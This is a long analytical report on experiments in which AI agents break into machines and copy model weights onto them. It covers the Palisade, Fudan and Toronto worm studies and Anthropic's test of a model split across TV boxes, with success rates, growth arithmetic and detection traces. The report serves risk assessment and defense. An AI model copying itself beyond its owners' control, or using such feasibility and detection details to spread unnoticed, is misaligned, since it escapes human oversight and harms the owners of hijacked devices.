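The Fudan results suggest that a fairly small model is enough if someone provides the hardware. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral each succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three. This difference could partly be luck, but models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to succeed more often, and no model that averaged below 39 points succeeded.

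Pan and colleagues made the task easier by putting the login details for the target machine in the prompt and giving that machine an 80 GB data-center GPU. They argue that replication still takes more than copying and pasting, because the model also has to get the copy running. They deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the model had to work out what was missing.

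In AISI's tests, the models were good at renting servers through cloud companies' websites, but every model failed a simulated identity check. These failures fit the argument that paying for hardware is the easiest step to stop, though AISI expected newer image generators to help models pass such checks.

### Palisade Research's test

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Palisade gave the agent a single prompt and the address of a server with a security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, copy a model's weights and the surrounding software onto it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

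News reports gave success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. Both match the paper's figures (29 of 36 runs and 16 of 48), which exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the rates fall to 72% and 27%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its rate falls from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since people can retrain open-weight models not to refuse.

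The closed models did not copy themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 GB. Its 81% success rate therefore measures how often it broke into a server and installed a different model. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, so each success produced another equally capable attacker.

The next table shows how far the runs got, leaving out refusals.

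| Model doing the work | Runs | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but almost never got a model running on it. All of the improvement over the next nine months came from better copying and starting of the model. This step hardly exists for a botnet like Mirai, whose bot is one small file that starts at once. According to Air and colleagues, the open-weight models' failures at this stage usually came from slow transfers or from the agent filling its context window (the text it can handle at once), not a lack of ability. However,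 the size of the context window an agent can use depends partly on the machine's memory.

Qwen3.6-27B had a higher success rate than the larger Qwen3.5-122B, but the two ran with different agent software, and the larger one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 10 billion parameters per token. With 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. Two models with 35 billion parameters can be compared more directly because they used the same software and hardware. The older one, Qwen3.5-35B, never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor did in 4 of 31. This is slight evidence that models of a fixed size are getting better at spreading.

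Every target machine had enough GPU memory for the model being copied to it. Qwen3.5-122B needed two 80 GB H100s, and the smaller models needed one 80 GB A100. Air and colleagues note that the smaller models are within the size range that Epoch AI thinks can run on a top gaming card. They did not run the test on such a card, though, and Qwen3.6-27B would need quantization to fit.

### From one copy to the next

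A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help, so each copy must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues tested whether a model could do this by starting Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one prompt. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each machine had an 80 GB data-center GPU.

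This shows that a chain is possible, but the paper gives no success rate for such chains. At a success rate of one in three, an agent with a single try at each machine would complete a three-step chain about once in 27 runs. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers started each new round from a saved successful copy. The success rate was 19% against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline does not prove that the copies were getting worse.

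Palisade also published a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves, and they're getting better* explains that it combines the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The result is easy to approximate. Suppose every copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for each replication. If 81% of attacks succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 per round:

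1.81^16 ≈ 13,300 copies after 16 rounds, or 12 hours

This calculation works only if every copy spreads as well as Claude Opus 4.6. But in the experiment, Opus 4.6 left behind copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time. At that rate, one copy would grow to about 16 in the same 16 rounds. Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy itself, would reach about 100. Before there could be 13,000 copies of Opus 4.6, someone would have to steal its weights and find machines that could run it.

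The simulation also assumes unlimited targets, which matters just as much. Even if all 13,000 copies were of Qwen3.5-122B, they would need 26,000 H100s, more than twice the number that METR's staff disagreed about. Palisade's researchers call the simulation an upper limit and accept that a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful GPUs by itself, but they expect the barriers to weaken as agents get better at hacking.

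### How soft the targets were

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In Qubit's Hungarian news report *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026), Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, found the study interesting but saw no realistic danger yet to well-protected companies or banks, because the researchers had built the flaws on purpose.

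Air and colleagues accept most of this. Each target had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the application on it held login details for the server, which real web applications rarely do. The agent also knew which machine to attack. They answer that other researchers have shown models getting better at breaking in, and that their own work shows what an agent can do afterwards. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment, but the success rates are still a poor guide to attacks on real companies.

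O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new machine would be so noticeable that a skilled attacker would avoid it. Air and colleagues reply that people who work with AI move large models all the time, and that their agents transferred the files in several ways. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as an ordinary user would. Air and colleagues also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

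O'Reilly is probably right that a transfer of 119 GB would stand out in an ordinary office. It might look routine on a server that runs AI models, and the agent could install this model only on such servers. The objection is also weaker for smaller models, such as a 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B.

Each copy still needs a GPU. Air and colleagues write that few servers facing the internet have suitable ones, and that finding those that are also open to attack is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. If one vulnerable server in a thousand had such a GPU, an agent with a success rate of 33% would have to try about 3,000 vulnerable servers for each new copy. By contrast, Mirai could use almost any device that accepted one of its passwords.

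The models in these runs were following instructions to replicate. Air and colleagues cite AISI as finding no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating known attacks than about AI running out of control. Who starts the first copy makes little difference to the hardware required, because the copy needs the same memory either way.

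### The Toronto worm

An agent can spread to machines without GPUs if a few powerful machines run the model for them. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from Toronto, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow tested this design in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB GPU. They withheld the model's name and much of the worm's design to avoid helping criminals.

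The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a test network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it correctly identified a weakness in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also states that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is a share of the 31.3 machines in which it identified a weakness. The worm took over 70% of all 33 machines.

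The following table totals the paper's results for individual machines, counting one chance per machine in each run. A setup error made one of the GPU machines impossible to take over in ten runs, so the table omits those ten chances.

| Type of machine | Number in the network | Meant to run the model? | Full control, out of all chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux servers and workstations | 20 | No | 200 of 300 (67%) |
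| Linux machines with a GPU | 5 | Yes | 56 of 65 (86%) |
| Windows machines | 4 | No | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| IoT devices | 4 | No | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The worm did well against the IoT devices, which were virtual machines running a small version of Linux. They represented a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. A real camera might not have enough memory for the worm's program and the other software it needs, even without a model.

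The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because it called its model hundreds of times for each target, whereas Mirai tried a few passwords and moved on. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives defenders more time than they have against an ordinary worm, but they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to reduce that time.

### Where the worm did its thinking

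In the 15 main runs, all copies of the worm sent their requests to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network, because the researchers did not have enough GPUs to equip every copy of the network. When the worm took over one of the five GPU machines meant to run the model, it started another copy of itself there, but that copy also used the pool instead of running the model on the machine.

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They gave the worm full access to the GPU machines and had it install the model and start a copy that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Starting a copy without its own model worked in 30 of the 32. The researchers argue that the shared pool did not inflate how far the worm spread, because a copy that fails to install the model can keep using an earlier GPU. They concede that the pool may have made the worm faster than one that started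 with a single GPU.

One experiment showed a worm spreading with computing power from outside, and the other showed that the worm could usually install its model when given access. No run showed a worm operating only on the GPUs it had captured, so Clark's (2026) announcement in *Import AI 467* that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here" goes further than the evidence.

A rough calculation shows how many it would need. The 30 GPUs served 15 networks at once, each with about 20 copies of the worm by the end, so one GPU was enough for about ten copies. The share of copies that captured GPUs can support is then:

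share supported = share of machines with a suitable GPU × chance of installing the model × copies served per GPU

In the test network, 15% of the machines had a GPU, which gives 0.15 × 0.69 × 10, or about 1, so the worm could just about have supported itself. If only 1% of machines had a suitable GPU, the result would be 0.07. The copies would spend most of their time waiting, and reaching half the network might take ten weeks instead of five days. In a home with a router, a camera and a TV box, the result would be zero, and the worm could not run its model once it lost contact with GPUs elsewhere. These figures rely on an estimate that one GPU can serve ten copies, but the researchers did not test how many it could serve before the worm slowed down.

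At the same ratio, a million active copies of a thinking worm would need about 100,000 GPUs. In the earlier example, a botnet of a million hijacked devices with occasional help from a model needed only 43 servers, or 344 GPUs, because the model wrote far less for each device. An operator could save hardware by having most of the worm's copies wait for orders, but those copies would then be little different from ordinary bots.

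Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. By that count, 100,000 GPUs would be less than 1% of the total. But because ownership is so concentrated, capturing that many unnoticed would be much harder than it seems from the percentage.

Defenders could also concentrate on the GPU machines. Disabling every GPU the worm can reach would stop it, although Guan and colleagues claim that it would survive the loss of any subset of the hijacked machines. They describe it as having no single point of failure because its copies can switch to another GPU when one goes offline. In the test network, defenders who found the five GPU machines could have left the other 28 without a working model, provided the worm had no GPUs outside the network. In the main runs, every request also passed through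 the first infected machine on its way to the pool, so removing that machine would presumably have cut off all the others.

O'Reilly's criticism of Palisade's targets applies here too. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had antivirus or similar software, and each could connect to all the others. Guan and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether a model could use reasoning to break into many different machines, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection. They also chose to give the worm no means of hiding. They acknowledge that even basic division of the network into separate parts would have substantially limited the worm's spread.

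Even under these conditions, only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code or commands. It made up for this by trying again with other copies. On three machines, the researchers planted flaws that had become public only after the model's training. Given published information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This supports the argument that a small model can use a flaw once someone else has found and described it.

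### How capable a model has to be

The software around the model accounts for part of these results. Guan and colleagues gave their worm ready-made tools for installing copies, because the model often made mistakes when it wrote the commands itself. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Guan and colleagues think earlier tests underestimated small models by giving them too little help of this kind. The smallest model that could replicate would therefore depend on how much of the work a person had already automated.

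With such help, models with roughly 14 to 35 billion parameters can copy themselves to a prepared machine, though not reliably. Results from Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic support the same conclusion.

The table below lists the main results from the three studies that tested complete copies. An asterisk marks memory calculated at 16 bits per parameter. The Mistral model would have needed 246 GB at that precision, so the copy on a single 80 GB GPU presumably used quantized weights. The success rates are not directly comparable, because Palisade's agents had to break into the target, while Pan and colleagues gave the models access to it, as did Guan and colleagues in their GPU test.

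| Model copied | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Target's GPU memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (Fudan) | 15 billion | 30 GB* | 80 GB | 30%, access given |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Fudan) | 33 billion | 66 GB* | 80 GB | 70%, access given |
| Mistral Large (Fudan) | 123 billion | About 62 GB at 4 bits | 80 GB | 70%, access given |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Palisade) | 27 billion | 54 GB* | 80 GB | 33% |
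| Qwen3.6-35B (Palisade) | 35 billion | 70 GB* | 80 GB | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Palisade) | 122 billion | 119 GB | 160 GB | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, installed by GPT-5.4 (Palisade) | 122 billion | 119 GB | 160 GB | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, installed by Claude Opus 4.6 (Palisade) | 122 billion | 119 GB | 160 GB | 81% |
| Unnamed model (Toronto) | Not published | Less than 80 GB | At least 80 GB | 69%, access given |

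## A test of small models on cheap consumer devices

In the experiments at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto, every machine meant to run a copied model had a data-center GPU. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic looked at what models could do without one, and published their results on October 12, 2026. They were interested in what they call a weight-based replicator, which Tom's Hardware describes as malware that carries a model's weights, and the software for running them, to each new device. According to Volný, it would have to find a target on the network, gain the right to run programs on it, send over the weights and software, start inference there, and repeat the process from the new device.

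Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process in separate experiments. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that, according to the company, no fully autonomous replicator exists today.

### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

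Installing a language model takes more work than installing a bot. The device needs suitable inference software, the right drivers for any GPU, and a copy of the weights small enough for its memory. An agent can work out much of this by trying commands and reading the error messages.

Zhou and Freeman gave this task to Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, which got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that these included Nvidia's Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card, and data-center chips from Google and AMD. Most of these are far more powerful than a TV box, so the result is better evidence that a small model can adapt to new hardware than that it can run on cheap appliances.

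Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor and one of the researchers who reconstructed Mirai's growth, doubts that adaptability is new. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points out that Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different processors. A person had to at least recompile the program for each new type of processor. Bailey thinks it would be new for a model to do this work, but he does not think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

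The researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for later copies of itself. The first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time. Later generations, which could read their predecessors' notes, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, according to Volný. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* attributes the 84% to the fifth generation. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the text it received changed.

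A small model that does not understand a device may fail on it every time, but notes shared between copies could help. If one copy finds a command that works, it can pass the command on to later copies. With two independent attempts, a success rate of 45% gives a 70% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 84% gives 97%. Notes about one kind of TV box might not help much with another kind, but a botnet often contains thousands of identical devices.

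### One model across fifteen TV boxes

For the test, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in total. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, so they split the model across several boxes, a technique called sharding. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

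At 4 bits per parameter, the model's 26 billion parameters take up 13 GB, or about 0.87 GB per box. Tom's Hardware writes that the boxes had 4 GB of memory, which it calls a relative luxury for this kind of device. Volný gives a range of 1 to 4 GB. A box with 1 GB would have almost nothing left for its operating system. If each 1 GB box could spare half a gigabyte, the model would need 26 of them.

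To write a token, the first box does the calculations for its two layers and sends the intermediate result to the second box, which does the same for the next two layers. When the fifteenth box finishes, the token is ready and the process starts again for the next one. Because the boxes take turns, the group combines their memory but not their speed. The group produced 0.39 tokens per second, or one every 2.6 seconds, which is about 0.17 seconds per box.

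Reading the weights probably accounts for only a small part of this time. Gemma uses about 4 billion parameters per token, which take up 2 GB at 4 bits each. A TV box that reads its memory at 6.4 GB per second would need 0.31 seconds to read them, which would limit it to about 3.2 tokens per second, eight times the measured speed. The rest of the time presumably went into arithmetic on slow processors and sending results between boxes. Better software might save some of that time.

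In a real botnet, the boxes would be in different homes and would have to send their results over the internet. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra 0.05 seconds, the speed would fall from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens per second. An extra 0.1 seconds per transfer would reduce it to 0.25, a moderate loss for a system that is already so slow.

Unplugged boxes would be a bigger problem, because the model can run only when all 15 boxes are online. If each box is online 95% of the time, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time (0.95^15). Storing each part of the model on two boxes would let it run 96% of the time, but each copy of the model would then need 30 boxes instead of 15.

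### The copying trial

The researchers tested copying on a different set of machines: eight computers in Google's cloud, each running an emulator, a program that imitates an Android device. An agent started on one of them and had to spread to the others through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a connection that developers use to install and test software. They left this connection open without a password.

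GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware. It ran on a separate server and sent commands from there, because the emulated devices were far too small for it. Instead of copying itself, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device it reached. Even that model takes up 4 GB at 4 bits, which is all the memory the better TV boxes have.

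This resembles the Toronto worm, whose copies also relied on GPUs outside the network. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would presumably have stopped the spreading, because Llama 3.1 8B would have had to take over. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. Some could query a larger model for help but could not make meaningful use of that option.

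The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could complete the sequence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that only GLM-5.2 could do so among the open-weight models it tested. Both reports can be right if the stronger models are closed. Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With four successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to almost 100%.

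Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, thought the trial was "engineered to succeed". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports three of his objections: the target machines could be accessed without a login, the researchers told the programs to spread, and the researchers' testing software launched the programs.

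Anthropic concedes the first point, calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success" because breaking in took no skill. But Volný reports that some of the TV boxes in Kimwolf left the factory with the same connection open, so the open connection in the test is somewhat realistic for TV boxes. It would be much harder to justify for a smart oven or a refrigerator from a well-known brand.

The second objection matters less if the concern is crime than if it is that a model might start spreading unprompted, because a criminal can give the same instruction. Developers of open-weight models also could not rely on training them to refuse. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that practically any published method for removing a model's safeguards succeeded in the company's work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

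Kurtzer's third objection is the most serious of the three. A replicator has to start each new copy without help, and many of Palisade's runs failed at that stage. If the testing software did part of this work, the trial probably made the sequence look easier than it is.

Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reports an objection from Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, that the model capable of spreading ran on separate servers. Townhall adds that the alarming interpretation comes from combining two unconnected experiments, one in which a model ran on cheap hardware but did not spread, and another in which a model directed the spreading but did not run on such hardware. This description of the evidence is accurate and is consistent with Anthropic's own account of what is still missing.

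### The gap between capable models and cheap devices

La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic describes the remaining gap as one between a floor and a ceiling that do not yet cross. The floor is the smallest model that can complete the whole copying sequence, and the ceiling is the largest model that cheap devices can hold. In these experiments, the smallest open-weight model that succeeded had 744 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the largest model that ran on the TV boxes, which had 26 billion.

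Improvements in small models are more likely to close this gap than adding more boxes to run a larger model. At 4 bits per parameter and the same load per box, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes. A single layer takes up almost 5 GB, which is more memory than a box has, so several boxes would have to share each layer and exchange results far more often.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a measure of general ability that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Zhou and Freeman used it to project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Anthropic thinks small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after".

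This date could be too early because the index measures general ability rather than copying, which requires a long series of correct steps. Canal told Engadget that he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027, but acknowledged that Anthropic may have better information. Osman's 18-month forecast for a single RTX 5090 also implies a later date, even though that card can hold models larger than 30 billion parameters.

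The date could also be too late, because GLM-5.2 may be considerably better than this task requires. The minimum ability needed lies somewhere between that of GLM-5.2 and that of the best model that failed, so a small model might succeed before it matches GLM-5.2 in general ability. Consumer devices may also become able to run more capable models. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in chips for running small models.

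Whether a model under 30 billion parameters has already passed the test depends on the hardware it has to spread to. Qwen3.6-27B passed one version in May 2026, when it broke into Palisade's GPU servers and copied itself there in a third of its runs. Anthropic's version requires a model that could also run on cheap devices. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune still called that danger theoretical, citing the gap Anthropic had described in October.

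Even a 30-billion-parameter model that met the standard would need about 15 TV boxes working together. A single box could run a model with only about 4 billion parameters, and Anthropic's projection does not cover models that small. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Global News that the post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction. She said nobody yet knows how likely models are to spread autonomously, only that it is possible but not guaranteed.

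### What two million boxes could compute

Anthropic also estimated how much computing power a botnet the size of Kimwolf would have if its devices ran Gemma in groups of 15:

2,000,000 devices ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies of the model

133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

Anthropic equates this to roughly 40 H100s, or five servers with eight each, which implies 1,300 tokens per second for each H100. The speed rule gives a ceiling of about 1,675 tokens per second for one stream of text with a 4-bit Gemma, so an H100 might generate 1,300 without batching. An H100 processing many streams at once could generate far more, and fewer than 40 would then match the whole botnet. Volný therefore gives 40 as a maximum.

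The comparison assumes that every group is complete and online. If each box were online 95% of the time and had no backup, the botnet would be equivalent to fewer than 20 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware calls the comparison "not particularly intimidating".

A total of 52,000 tokens per second is small for two million devices, but it is enough to write the 65,000 messages of Puri's Brexit campaign in about a minute and a half. In a day, the botnet could write 4.5 billion tokens, enough for about 90,000 agent tasks of 50,000 tokens each, not counting the time needed to read the results of commands. If only 13% of those tasks succeeded, the botnet would still complete almost 12,000 a day.

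Each copy would still be extremely slow. It would take 21 minutes to write a command preceded by 500 tokens of reasoning, so a defender who noticed an intrusion could change a password again before the model had responded to the previous change. A distilled model that reasoned at length and used 250,000 tokens on a task would need more than a week to finish it. More boxes would allow more tasks to run at the same time, but they would not make any single task faster or make Gemma better at hacking.

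Such a botnet could also flood websites and relay traffic, as Kimwolf does. It would not need a language model for either.

### How fast it could grow

A replicator would also have to build this botnet while running at the speed of its own hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimated that a model running on the TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host if it were Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours if it were Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma would generate roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. Ordinary malware can start within seconds on a type of device it was written for.

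Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest of these speeds. Multiplying two million by 28 hours gives about the same figure. This is the total amount of work. The calendar time would be shorter because each new copy can set up further copies, so a growing number of agents share the work. If one set-up serves a group of 15 boxes, the total falls to about 430 agent-years.

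Suppose the botnet starts with one group of 15 boxes, and every group sets up one more in each round. The number of groups then doubles with each round:

2^17 = 131,072 groups, or about 2 million boxes, after 17 rounds

At three days per round, near the fast end of Gemma's range, this takes 51 days. This estimate assumes that no set-up fails, no box drops out, and vulnerable boxes are always easy to find. The last assumption becomes harder to meet as the botnet grows, since the final round alone requires about a million new boxes.

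Failed set-ups would slow the growth. If 45% of set-ups succeeded, as in the first generation of Qwen3.5-9B, the number of groups would grow by a factor of 1.45 per round, and reaching the same size would take 32 rounds. At a success rate of 84%, it would take just over 19 rounds. The notes could therefore save a replicator about two-fifths of the time.

The time needed also depends heavily on whether the model can reuse its work within a group. If it had to repeat the full set-up for each of the 15 boxes, the work would take about two years instead of seven weeks. Such repetition seems unlikely for boxes of the same type, because the commands that worked on the first should work on the others.

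Removals have an even stronger effect, because they compound in the same way as growth:

growth per round = 2 × share of groups that survive the round

The table applies this to Anthropic's set-up times. It uses groups of 15 throughout, although Qwen3.5-9B would fit on fewer boxes. Smaller groups would add one or two rounds. The last column gives the daily loss at which the botnet stops growing.

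| Model and set-up time | 17 rounds without losses | Same size, losing 10% of groups per day | Daily loss that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 28 hours | 20 days | 24 days | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 51 hours | 36 days | 53 days | 28% |
| Gemma, 71 hours | 50 days | 91 days | 21% |
| Gemma, 150 hours | 106 days | Almost 6 years | 10.5% |

Removing 10% of the groups each day would hardly slow the fastest version but would almost stop the slowest. Defenders would have more time to respond to a replicator that takes days to copy itself than they had with Mirai.

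Sharding makes losses worse. If a group stops working when any of its 15 boxes drops out, losing 0.7% of the boxes per day stops 10% of the groups. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 74% of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days even when internet providers did not notify their customers. That is about 9% of devices per day, which would stop about three-quarters of the groups every day, far more than any version in the table could replace.

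A group that could quickly bring in a spare box would avoid most of this damage, losing only about 9% of its boxes per day. Even the slowest version in the table would then grow, though only by about 10% per round. The botnet's survival would therefore depend on this repair skill, which Anthropic's experiments do not seem to have tested.

### Whether it would have to copy the whole model

Bailey thinks the term "self-replicating" is misleading here. In the copying trial, GLM-5.2 installed a different model, and in the TV box experiment no single device held a complete model. He told Engadget that this differs from a worm, which copies all of its code to each new machine. A group of 15 boxes that set up another complete group would arguably have replicated itself, but neither experiment included this.

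Bailey expects something more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other software. It would take instructions from elsewhere in the botnet, as in the mixed design described earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also acknowledges that some hijacked machines could do without a model and that others could download the weights from public sites.

Such a botnet would avoid the slow set-up on most of its devices and could spread as fast as ordinary malware wherever its standard methods worked. It would also need fewer boxes to run the model. At the 500 tokens a day per device assumed earlier, two million devices would need a billion tokens a day. A group of 15 boxes generates about 34,000 tokens a day, so the botnet would need about 30,000 groups, or 445,000 boxes. Less than a quarter of the devices would therefore have to hold part of the model.

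Running a language model would still be a poor use of TV boxes. By the estimate in the earlier section on small models, about 1,600 hijacked gaming PCs running a 27-billion-parameter model could generate as many tokens as the TV boxes, and each PC would respond almost twenty times as fast. A replicator that could choose its hardware would have good reason to look for gaming PCs or GPU servers first and to use TV boxes only for scanning, flooding and relaying.

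Anthropic does not claim to know which form replication will take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers as suggesting a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacking model that breaks into data centers, or a model that scams people for computing credits. TechRadar adds a replicator that steals login details and uses commercial AI services. The last three would depend on other people's powerful hardware, so the TV box results provide little evidence about how well they would work.

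Engadget notes that Anthropic filed to go public soon after publishing the study, and asks whether the warning was a form of marketing. Canal thinks AI companies are more likely to be worried about reckless competitors. Despite his objections, Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear. He thinks they will mainly change who does the work of building a botnet, and that the defenses will be familiar ones, such as security updates, good passwords and isolating devices from one another.

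## What defenders could see on hijacked consumer devices

Updates and good passwords help keep attackers out of a device, but somebody has to notice the attackers who get in. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, who observed 17 customers of an internet provider trying to clean infected devices, write that devices are often compromised without the owner's knowledge. A 50-kilobyte bot gives the owner of a cheap appliance little to notice. A language model needs thousands of times as much memory and may compute for hours, but defenders can notice this only if they check the device or its traffic.

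### Traces on the device

The table compares a small bot with Gemma 4 26B-A4B split across 15 TV boxes, as in Anthropic's test, and with a 3-billion-parameter model running on a single box.

| Trace | Small bot | One of 15 boxes sharing Gemma | Single box with a small model | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | About 50 KB | 0.87 GB plus cache | 1.5 GB plus cache | Owner, security software |
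| Processor load | Low except during attacks | At most 7% of the time | Almost constant while working | Owner, security software |
| Extra heat and power | Little | Little | A few watts | Owner |
| Download | Tens of kilobytes | 0.87 GB | 1.5 GB | Internet provider, host of the weights |
| Traffic with other devices | Scans and orders | Steady messages to the same boxes | Depends on the task | Internet provider |

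Memory use is the hardest of these to hide, because a model whose weights don't stay in memory has to reread them from storage for every token. On a box with 1 GB of memory, the owner's video apps would probably crash or keep restarting. On a box with 4 GB, the owner might notice nothing unless she opened a rarely used settings menu.

Processor load is a fairly weak sign because the 15 boxes take turns. Each box works for at most 0.17 seconds of the 2.6 seconds that a token takes, or about 7% of the time. Running a share of Gemma might therefore heat a box less than taking part in a flood, which raised the energy use of Tushir and colleagues' test board by more than a third. An operator could fill the idle time by having the group write several texts at once, but each text would need its own cache.

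A single box running its own model would be busy for hours at a time. If this added 5 watts around the clock, the box would use an extra 3.6 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost about 60 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, too little for anyone to notice on an electricity bill.

Owners of gaming PCs, the home computers that run models best, also have the best chance of noticing an agent. A top graphics card can draw around 500 watts, or 12 kilowatt-hours a day, about 40% of what an average American home uses. That would add about $60 to the monthly bill, and the fans would be audible. An agent that ran only eight hours a night would be harder to notice, because it would add only $20 and might not slow down any games.

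Security software could help on a PC, but cheap TV boxes rarely have any. Antivirus programs mostly look for malicious code. A model's weights are numbers, not code, and many people install inference software on purpose. A security company could recognize a well-known model's files, but quantizing or retraining the model would change them. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) describes technology companies racing to build AI into phones, laptops, cars and household devices. If they succeed, it will become normal for a device to have a few gigabytes of weights in memory.

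### Traffic from a model split across 15 boxes

Fifteen TV boxes in different homes, constantly exchanging parts of a calculation, might seem very easy to detect. The amount of data they exchange is small, however. When a box has finished its two layers, it passes on one list of numbers per token, and the length of that list is the model's layer width:

bytes per token between two boxes = layer width × bytes per number

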